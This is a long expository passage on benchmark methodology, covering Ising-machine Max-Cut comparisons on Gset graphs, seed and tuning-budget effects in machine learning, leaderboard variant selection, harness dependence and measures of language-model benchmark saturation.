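The targets also came from the D-Wave machine's own results, set at a level it could be expected to reach within 352 milliseconds. Such targets suit a machine that finds good solutions quickly. A slower program that is better at finding the optimum could lose this comparison but win one with stricter targets.

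*A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (Çalıkyılmaz, Nayak and Groppe, 2026) tests three families of heuristics with time limits between 50 and 500 milliseconds. Each family gave the best results for some combinations of time limit and task, so a table of results for a single time limit may not apply to a user who has more or less time.

### Ties on the Gset graphs

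Max-Cut is a common test for annealing machines. The task is to split the points (vertices) of a network, or graph, into two groups so that the lines (edges) between the groups have the largest possible total weight. The machine represents each point as a spin, whose sign gives the point's group. Gset is a public collection of 71 graphs for this task. Papers usually compare their results with the best cut in the literature, though nobody has proved that cut optimal for many of the graphs.

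Van Vooren, Van der Sande and Verschaffelt (2026), in *Beyond Gradient Descent*, simulated analog Ising machines, which store each spin as a continuous quantity and read only its sign at the end. They compared four rules for updating these quantities. Gradient descent always moves downhill in energy, while momentum also carries over some of the previous movement. Adam, a standard method in machine learning, adjusts its step size as well, and first-order Adam is a simplified version of it. These are some of their best cuts:

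| Graph | Best known | First-order Adam | Adam | Momentum | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 11,624 | 11,624 | 11,624 | 11,624 | 11,624 |
| G10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| G43 | 6,660 | 6,660 | 6,660 | 6,660 | 6,659 |
| G32 | 1,410 | 1,406 | 1,394 | 1,394 | 1,396 |
| G35 | 7,687 | 7,675 | 7,665 | 7,622 | 7,623 |

On the first ten graphs, all four methods came within 2 of the best-known cut value, and on six of those graphs they all matched it. The methods differed more on harder graphs. Over all 47 graphs, first-order Adam matched the best-known value 28 times, Adam 24 times, momentum 10 times and gradient descent 7 times.

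Each figure is the best from seven rounds of tuning. Each round tried 1,000 settings with 400 runs per setting, so every entry for a Gset graph took 2.8 million runs. Van Vooren and colleagues disclose this and gave every method the same budget. But a reader can't tell from the cuts alone how easily a method found them.

The methods' times to target differ even where their cuts are nearly the same. The target was 99.5% of the best-known cut, or 11,566 on G1. On G1 to G5, where the cuts differ by at most 1, first-order Adam reached the target about ten times faster than the other three methods. On G43 to G47, it was typically 100 times faster than momentum and gradient descent, although their best cuts were no more than 3 below the best-known values. On many of the hardest graphs, momentum and gradient descent never reached the target.

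These ratios are less exact than the ranking. Van Vooren and colleagues' formula multiplies the number of runs by the average time successful runs took to reach the target, instead of by the full length of a run. Suppose half the runs reach the target after 15 units of time on average, and the other half fail after 150. The formula gives about 100 units, which is less than the length of one failed run. First-order Adam also had the highest success rates, so the formula probably doesn't explain its lead, but it could change the size of that lead.

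The time scale is also a problem because simulated time does not correspond to seconds on a particular machine, and because the two Adam methods had a tunable learning rate, which scales each step, while the other two had a fixed one. When Van Vooren and colleagues adjusted for this as strictly as they could, the gaps narrowed. The times became similar on weighted graphs where all four methods reached the target.

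They also tested the methods as ordinary computer programs. The simulations of analog machines had needed very small time steps to remain accurate, but a program can take larger ones, so they could now tune gradient descent's step size on unweighted graphs. On those graphs, all four methods performed comparably, with computing times mostly within a factor of ten. On the hardest weighted graphs, only the two Adam methods consistently reached the target. Much of the Adam methods' lead on easier graphs therefore depends on which settings can be tuned for each method, but their lead on hard weighted graphs is more robust.

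The reported times exclude time spent on tuning, which Johnson would have included. The tuning also used the best-known cut to measure success. Van Vooren and colleagues acknowledge that a user with a new problem would usually have no such value and would need another way to choose the settings.

### Best of five with the spread

Shaglel, Kirsch and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem*, tested Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip that runs a variant of simulated annealing. They ran every program five times with different seeds and compared the best results. They defend this choice by arguing that users can restart a program a few times and will keep the best result.

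Their data include the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation for each graph, not just the best score. They also plot the variation between runs, which was generally very small. The running times are still a weakness, because they pair the best cut with the shortest time among the runs that found it. Johnson criticized this practice, since a user who does five runs one after another has to wait for all of them.

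Shaglel and colleagues checked their conclusions by comparing individual runs. For each graph, they paired the second-generation Digital Annealer's five runs with five runs of a strong competing heuristic to see which won at least three pairs. They counted ties as wins for the heuristic.

| Graphs | Annealer better on best of five | Tied on best of five | Annealer better in at least three pairs |
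|---|---|---|---|
| 1,306 with fewer than 2,048 vertices | 47% | 39% | 60% |
| 738 with 2,048 to 8,191 vertices | 69% | 12% | 73% |

The best-of-five scores did not exaggerate the annealer's advantage here, and on the smaller graphs they understated it. The annealer won most of the paired runs on 788 graphs but had the better best score on only 612, so its usual advantage disappeared on at least 176 graphs when each side kept its best result.

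The paired test also guards against reading too much into a few wins. On 14 graphs with whole-number weights, the third-generation annealer beat a D-Wave system that combines quantum and classical computing on 8, tied on 5 and lost on 1, but the comparison of individual runs showed no statistically significant difference.

Even in this careful study, the results depended on the annealer's settings. With its automatic scaling of the weights, the third-generation annealer beat the competing heuristics on 61% of 819 graphs. When Shaglel and colleagues scaled the weights by their own rule instead, the figure rose to 69%. They reported both results and kept the automatic setting for their comparisons with D-Wave and another solver.

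Four of the seven authors work for Fujitsu, and the company helps fund a fifth author's professorship. The annealer does many calculations in parallel, while the competing heuristics used a single thread. Shaglel and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the annealer in comparisons of elapsed time. The results are useful to someone choosing between these products, but they do not show that the annealer's algorithm is better.

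### Larger graphs that still separate methods

Shaglel and colleagues also ran both generations of the annealer on 16 Gset graphs for about ten seconds each. They compared the cuts with published results for QIS3, a solver by Yang and colleagues. The table gives some of the results:

| Graph | Vertices | QIS3 | Second-generation annealer | Third-generation annealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 800 | 11,624 | 11,624 | 11,624 |
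| G32 | 2,000 | 1,404 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| G35 | 2,000 | 7,673 | 7,686 | 7,686 |
| G57 | 5,000 | 3,466 | 3,470 | 3,482 |
| G63 | 7,000 | 26,949 | 27,012 | 27,003 |
| G65 | 8,000 | 5,502 | 5,460 | 5,534 |
| G72 | 10,000 | 6,916 | too large | 6,728 |

The two generations of annealer tied on all nine graphs with up to 3,000 vertices and differed on all five with 5,000 to 8,000. Some of these differences call for caution because the cuts differed by only 1 on one graph, and on G65 the newer annealer ran for 12.2 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the older one.

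Whether a graph is still useful as a benchmark depends on which methods are being compared. G32 distinguishes the annealer from QIS3 and from the four simulated analog machines in Van Vooren and colleagues, none of which got above 1,406. But both generations of the annealer reached the best-known cut of 1,410, so G32 can't distinguish them from each other. Adam also reached 1,410 when Van Vooren and colleagues ran it as an ordinary program.

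Size is only a rough guide to a graph's difficulty. Shaglel and colleagues also tested five solvers on small graphs with proven optima. All five found the optimum on every one of 30 graphs with 60 to 100 vertices. On another 30 graphs, with 100 to 300 vertices, no solver found more than six of the optima within the time limit.

On the largest graphs, the ranking can also reflect hardware limits more than the search method. QIS3 found better cuts than the third-generation annealer on G66 and G72, which have 9,000 and 10,000 vertices. Shaglel and colleagues attribute this to the annealer's chip, which holds at most 8,192 variables, so the software had to split both graphs.

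## Random seeds, tuning budgets and selected leaderboard entries, 2017–2026

Machine learning researchers face the same choices about runs, settings and baselines, usually without a known optimum to check their results against. A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them using randomly ordered data. Before training, the researcher chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the size of the network. Two runs with the same hyperparameters can produce networks of quite different quality, but researchers have a strong reason to do only a few runs because each one can take days.

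### Ten runs of the same program

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Many papers test new algorithms on simulated robots, such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure that learns to run, and Hopper, a one-legged figure that learns to hop.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran the well-known algorithm TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical hyperparameters and different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, so a difference this large would be rare if both groups came from the same distribution.

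There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them put most of the good runs in one group. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over five seeds can produce a false difference, but not how often it does. None of the papers on deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used more than five seeds, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

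Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the best few of several runs. Islam, Henderson and colleagues mention in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) that several well-known code collections included a routine for finding the best seed.

The choice of baseline program mattered at least as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size and two common activation functions, which are the formulas that each unit of a network applies to its input. The table gives the average reward on HalfCheetah over five runs, with the standard error:

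| Implementation of TRPO | tanh activation | ReLU activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 3,041 ± 161 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 784 ± 352 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 1,045 ± 114 |

A new method that scored 1,500 would beat TRPO in four of these six cases and lose in two. A researcher could honestly report that it beat TRPO without knowing that the original code scored higher.

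Which algorithm scores highest can also depend on the environment. DDPG earned about four times as much reward as TRPO on HalfCheetah but about half as much on Hopper. Small samples made some of these comparisons almost meaningless. On a walking task, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%.

Henderson and colleagues recommend running many different seeds, testing for significance, and fully disclosing hyperparameters and code for both the baseline and the new method. They also recommend checking that the baseline reaches its originally published performance.

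### Old designs with new settings

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether recent progress in language modeling came from better designs or better tuning. A language model predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

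The usual baseline was the LSTM, a network design from 1997. Two newer designs had reported better results on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. One was the recurrent highway network (RHN), and the other, NAS, came from an automated search through thousands of designs. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic program:

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Retuned, 10 million weights | Retuned, 24 million weights |
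|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million weights) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million weights) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It improved by more than 10 points, while the RHN improved by only about 3, probably because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. Melis and colleagues consider such tuning almost unavoidable when someone develops a new model. The LSTM's gain came from newer components as well as tuning. One such component, an extra layer that shrinks the network's output, improved some models by 2 to 5 points.

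The results do not show that the LSTM is always best. On Enwik8, a larger collection of text, all three designs scored about the same, and none matched the best published RHN, which had trained for about ten times as long. Melis and colleagues describe the designs as closely matched overall, although the RHN was almost 10 points behind the LSTM on a third collection, Wikitext-2.

They also checked whether the tuning program had just found lucky runs. It needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, so some could have scored well by chance. When they retrained the best models with new seeds, the original scores on the tuning data were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the new runs. They concluded that a 1-point difference between models was reliable on these datasets, so luck cannot explain a 10-point gain.

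The same check showed that a seed does not fully determine a run on a graphics processor. The processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Runs with the same seed varied almost as much as runs with different seeds.

Some later authors adopted the procedure. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) tuned its new design and the LSTM baseline with the same kind of program, although the new design had two more hyperparameters. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) recommend training all methods with the same procedure and comparing them with random search, which tries random designs and keeps the best. They cite an image classification experiment in which better training techniques, longer training and a wider network together raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while choosing the best network design added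 less than 1.

Unequal tuning was still a problem in 2025. Optimizers are the rules that adjust a network's weights during training, and most language models use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Several papers had claimed that a new optimizer trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned each of ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest, which reduces the training needed by about 9% rather than the half that a factor of 2 would save.

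Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, when the schedule lowers the learning rate. Anyone who compares them halfway through may therefore pick the wrong one. As with annealing, the comparison has to use runs that have completed their schedule.

### When the better model depends on the tuning budget

Giving two methods the same number of trials does not settle which is better, because the answer can change with the number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues propose that authors report expected validation performance, the best score that a researcher can expect after trying n random settings. (A validation score is measured on data set aside for choosing between settings.) If the authors have tried N settings, the estimate is

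E(best of n) = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n].

This is the same calculation as for the best of several runs, applied to settings instead of seeds. P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N observed scores at or below v. Calculating the estimate for every n from 1 to N gives a curve from the completed trials, without further experiments.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for two programs that sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the other a convolutional neural network. The best network scored 40.5% and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so the network would have ranked first in a conventional table. But their results show that logistic regression was better for anyone who could try fewer than about 10 settings.

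Logistic regression does even better when measured by computing time. Each trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 39 seconds for the network on a graphics processor. All 50 trials of logistic regression therefore took 78 seconds, as long as two trials of the network. The network needed about 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected 39.5%.

The curves can also indicate how much tuning went into a published result. For a program that answers questions about a text, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected score matched the published one. In another paper, a simple baseline reached its published score after an expected 2 trials, while the authors' new model needed 20. This suggests that the authors tuned the baseline much less, though they could instead have found good settings for the new model through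 experience.

Few authors published the information needed for such a check. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of values tried.

The formula assumes that trials are independent random draws, so it doesn't apply to a tuning program like Melis and colleagues', which uses earlier results to choose the next setting. The curve also depends on the range the settings are drawn from, and researchers may know a good range for a familiar method but not for a new one. Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, but they offer a rule for unequal budgets, which is that if the method with less tuning wins, tuning it more would not change the result. If the method with more tuning wins, the difference could come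 from the method, the tuning or both.

### Changing more than the seed

Authors who repeat their runs often change only the initial weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured how much other random choices matter in five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and an immunology problem. They varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs.

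Bouthillier and colleagues found that the largest source of variance in benchmark results was the choice of data for training and testing. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. To measure the effect of tuning, they repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times, with 200 trials each time. Repeating the search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on the tasks they studied.

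Running more seeds on the same data with the same hyperparameters can't remove this uncertainty, because all the runs share any good or bad luck in those choices. If single runs have variance V and the average correlation between them is ρ, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

The first part shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the variance never falls below V/2, so even a thousand runs are no better than two independent ones. Similarly, on the task where changing only the initial weights helped most, Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 such runs were about as informative as two runs with everything chosen afresh.

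Repeating the hyperparameter search for every run would solve the problem, but 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend doing the search once and varying everything else, including the data split. This took 21 hours and was much more accurate than varying only the initial weights, though on some tasks it was far less accurate than repeating the search.

They then simulated comparisons between two methods to see how often each decision rule was wrong. Comparing one run of each method found a false improvement in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful ones. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement found a false improvement in fewer than 5% of cases but missed about 90% of meaningful ones.

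The miss rate was high because the required gap was about two standard deviations. Bouthillier and colleagues considered an improvement meaningful if the new method would win at least 75% of paired runs, which corresponds to a gap of only about one standard deviation when scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Their own rule, which tests the share of paired runs that the new method wins, missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, with about 5% false positives.

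### How many runs a ranking needs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent gets two to three hours of practice on each of 26 video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from these runs to see how much the median could vary.

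"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) found that a reliable median score needs about 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered sufficient. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

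A best-score rule even reversed the ranking of two algorithms. CURL had a higher published median than the older DER, but CURL's evaluation involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. When they evaluated both algorithms the ordinary way, DER did clearly better.

Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend more reliable ways to summarize a small number of them. Their main proposal is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and, unlike the mean, doesn't depend heavily on one or two exceptional games. They also recommend reporting a bootstrap confidence interval instead of a single number.

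Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that this is enough. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen simple environments and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals were wrong.

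They conclude that researchers shouldn't trust such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Even at 100, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one was clearly better everywhere.

The two groups disagree partly because they want to know different things. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean because they care about algorithms that sometimes fail badly, and the interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the scores. They also apply a stricter test, requiring all the intervals in a comparison to be correct at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are too narrow with only three runs.

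Jordan and colleagues recommend relying less on rankings. They revive Hooker's distinction between competitive and scientific testing, and propose small experiments that explain why an algorithm works. In one of their examples, agents that start some attempts in rarely visited places learn good behavior over a larger part of a simple maze. They surveyed 144 experimental papers from a 2022 conference and found benchmark comparisons in 91% and explanatory experiments in 35%.

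The number of runs also depends on the size of the difference that a researcher wants to detect. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies a standard formula to language models that developers train further with reinforcement learning:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · 2σ² / Δ².

Here n is the number of seeds for each of the two methods, σ the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true difference. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as in Verma's experiments, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. (The rounded constants give 98 for the last figure, but more exact ones give 98.1, which rounds up to 99.)

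The formula applies to variation between separate training runs, not between test questions or stages of a single run. Reducing this variation can take fewer resources than doing more runs, since cutting the standard deviation to a third cuts the number of seeds needed to a ninth. Verma reports that one setup with lower numerical precision reduced the requirement from 56 seeds to about 7, but the result comes from one person's experiments and may not hold elsewhere.

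Some papers use the better statistics. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals and cites Agarwal and colleagues. But Jordan and colleagues write that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous and resource-intensive methods, and Verma still describes one or three seeds as the usual basis for reported gains.

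### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers can choose which models to enter on a leaderboard, as well as which runs to report. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two answers from anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of comparisons between them.

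*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few large developers could privately test several unreleased variants of a model and make only the best one public. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the expected rating by about 100 points.

The operators replied that they publish only the rating of the model a developer releases, and that other developers could also test several variants. They rejected the simulation because it treated differences between variants as chance. They compared this to calling it unfair that the best shooter in a basketball league scores more often than the average player.

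A rough calculation supports part of this reply. If a variant receives 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of ten identical variants would be overrated by only about 10 points. For a gain of 100 points, the variants' true ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

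However, a variant that really does win more votes may simply suit Arena's users better, without being more capable in general. A developer with 27 attempts also has a much larger tuning budget than one with a single attempt, and the leaderboard does not show this. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. (Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models also compete on Arena.)

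Luck affects scores more when the test is small. Verma used about 36 questions from each of two benchmarks to choose between saved versions of a search agent. One version scored 66.7% and 41.7% on those questions, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions per benchmark.

### One model under two harnesses

A language model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory and prompts. A single setting can reverse a comparison. Verma reports that a trained model with 14 billion weights beat its original version by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next word, but trailed it by 23.6 points when a mode that makes the models reason at length before answering was turned on.

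ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive tasks whose rules the model has to work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on September 3, 2026. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task.

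The argument for using 62.7% is that the Standard harness doesn't depend on the developer, which makes it a better basis for comparing models. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness would set a tuned method against an untuned baseline.

The case for the 99.9% score is that the same model achieved it, so 62.7% was not the limit of its ability. The higher score would matter to a customer with access to OpenAI's features and to anyone trying to find out what the model can do. A common harness may also suit some models better than others, and Hooker similarly argued that default settings do not guarantee a fair comparison.

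OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but this is true only with the Provider Adapter harness, where a better model could gain at most 0.1 percentage points. With the Standard harness, a better model could still gain up to 37.3 points.

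## Measuring when a language-model benchmark is saturated, 2022–2026

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness. For most benchmarks, the more basic problem is that researchers have not agreed on how close the best scores must be to each other, or to the ceiling, before a benchmark counts as saturated.

### Plateaus in published records

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and tracked the best score published so far on each. They sorted 1,079 of the resulting curves, each with at least five entries over at least a year, into three groups. The best score rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, came close to its highest value early and then flattened in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in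 241.

A benchmark's record score can stop rising because the technology has stopped improving, because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or because scores have reached the ceiling. Ott and colleagues use the word saturation only for the last case. The late jumps are a reason for caution, since those benchmarks might have looked finished shortly before someone found a better method.

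To recognize saturation, a researcher needs to know the ceiling, which wrong labels can lower, but experts have checked it for hardly any benchmark. Ott and colleagues therefore measured each new record as a share of the total rise so far:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record).

If successive record scores are 60, 80 and 90, the two gains are 2/3 and 1/3 of the total improvement, whether the ceiling is 90 or 100. Measuring gains this way makes different benchmarks comparable, but it can't show whether further progress is possible.

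### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are also near the ceiling. If the scores are too close to distinguish but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, a hard test is stagnated if the best five models all score about 40%, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. In slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where this happened.

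The definition does not refer to human performance. Human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured, and a benchmark can still show which leading model is best even when all of them beat humans.

### How the index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the five best models on a leaderboard and calculate a standard error for the highest and the fifth highest:

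SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), with n_eff = n^α.

Here s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of test questions. With α = 1, this is the ordinary standard error of a success rate. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. They did not want the largest benchmarks to dominate the results, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand.

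The next step divides the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).

The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 up.

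Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test with 500 questions and the fifth best scores 93%. The verdict depends on α:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 1 | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 33.6 points | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| R | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| Saturation index | 0.996 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Level | very high | very high | low |

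Neither of the last two columns is fully satisfactory. With α = 1, the standard error is the usual one, but the label "low saturation" is misleading. Under Akhtar and colleagues' own test, two models are statistically tied at the 95% level when R is at most 1.96, so a model with R = 1.33 would count as tied with the leader. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of only 0.02, so most of the "low" range consists of benchmarks on which this test can't separate the first model from the fifth.

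With α = 0.5, the 2-point gap would need about 1.2 million questions to be significant, compared with about 1,080 if α were 1.

There is still a case for the lower value of α. The highest and lowest of five random draws are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so five equally good models with independent errors would typically have an R of about 1.64 with α = 1. Their index would be 0.07, which indicates low saturation even though the models do not differ. With α = 0.5 and 500 questions, the index would be about 0.89, which is more sensible.

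### Rankings hold up better than labels

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the results for the 60 benchmarks in their study:

| Change of setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks that kept their level |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but with α = 1 only 11 of the 60 kept their level. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes were between neighboring levels. Larger changes do occur, as their own worked cases show when α is set to 1:

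| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by how closely their top scores cluster than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

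The index also leaves out the second condition of the definition, because it uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and the leading model is always at that score. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation in the text, but readers could not tell that from the index alone.

Leaderboards also omit which questions each model failed, and this information could separate the models. In the 95% and 93% example, the leader fails 25 questions and the fifth model fails 35. If the fifth model fails the same 25 and ten more, the leader does better on all ten questions where they differ. Two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided only about 0.2% of the time. Comparing answers question by question, as Johnson recommended for heuristics, could therefore show a clear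 difference on a benchmark that the index labels as very highly saturated.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports by major developers from January 2022 to November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that had a usable leaderboard and appeared in at least five reports. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, for example in multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as age, size and answer format, and a second person reviewed every entry.

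Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. These counts depend on α. Setting α to 1 lowers the index of every benchmark with a gap between its first and fifth models, and setting α to 0 raises the index. The 29 may also include benchmarks that have stagnated, like LiveBench.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the properties. The evidence for age is modest. About 43% of the benchmarks released within the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age, citations did not reliably help predict saturation.

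The association with test size is partly built into the formula. If two models score 95% and 93%, the index is 0.92 on a test with 500 questions but 0.45 on one with 50,000. A larger test does measure small differences more precisely, which is a good reason to build one, but the regression isn't independent evidence of this because the index it predicts is calculated partly from test size.

Many developers keep test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers during training. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. Akhtar and Reuel go further in their slides and list the benefit of private test sets as a myth. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for instance,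 the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

Benchmarks with free-form answers (31) were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones (28). English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age differences still complicate this comparison.

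All these results come from a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so they show which benchmarks had closely clustered scores at that moment, not how quickly the scores converged. Akhtar and colleagues recommend following leaderboards over time, which would also help distinguish a temporary plateau from a permanent one.

### False ceilings in coding tests

A plateau can also come from faults in the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. For each task, the model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after engineers had filtered faulty tasks out of an earlier version, and used it to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

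The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a person.

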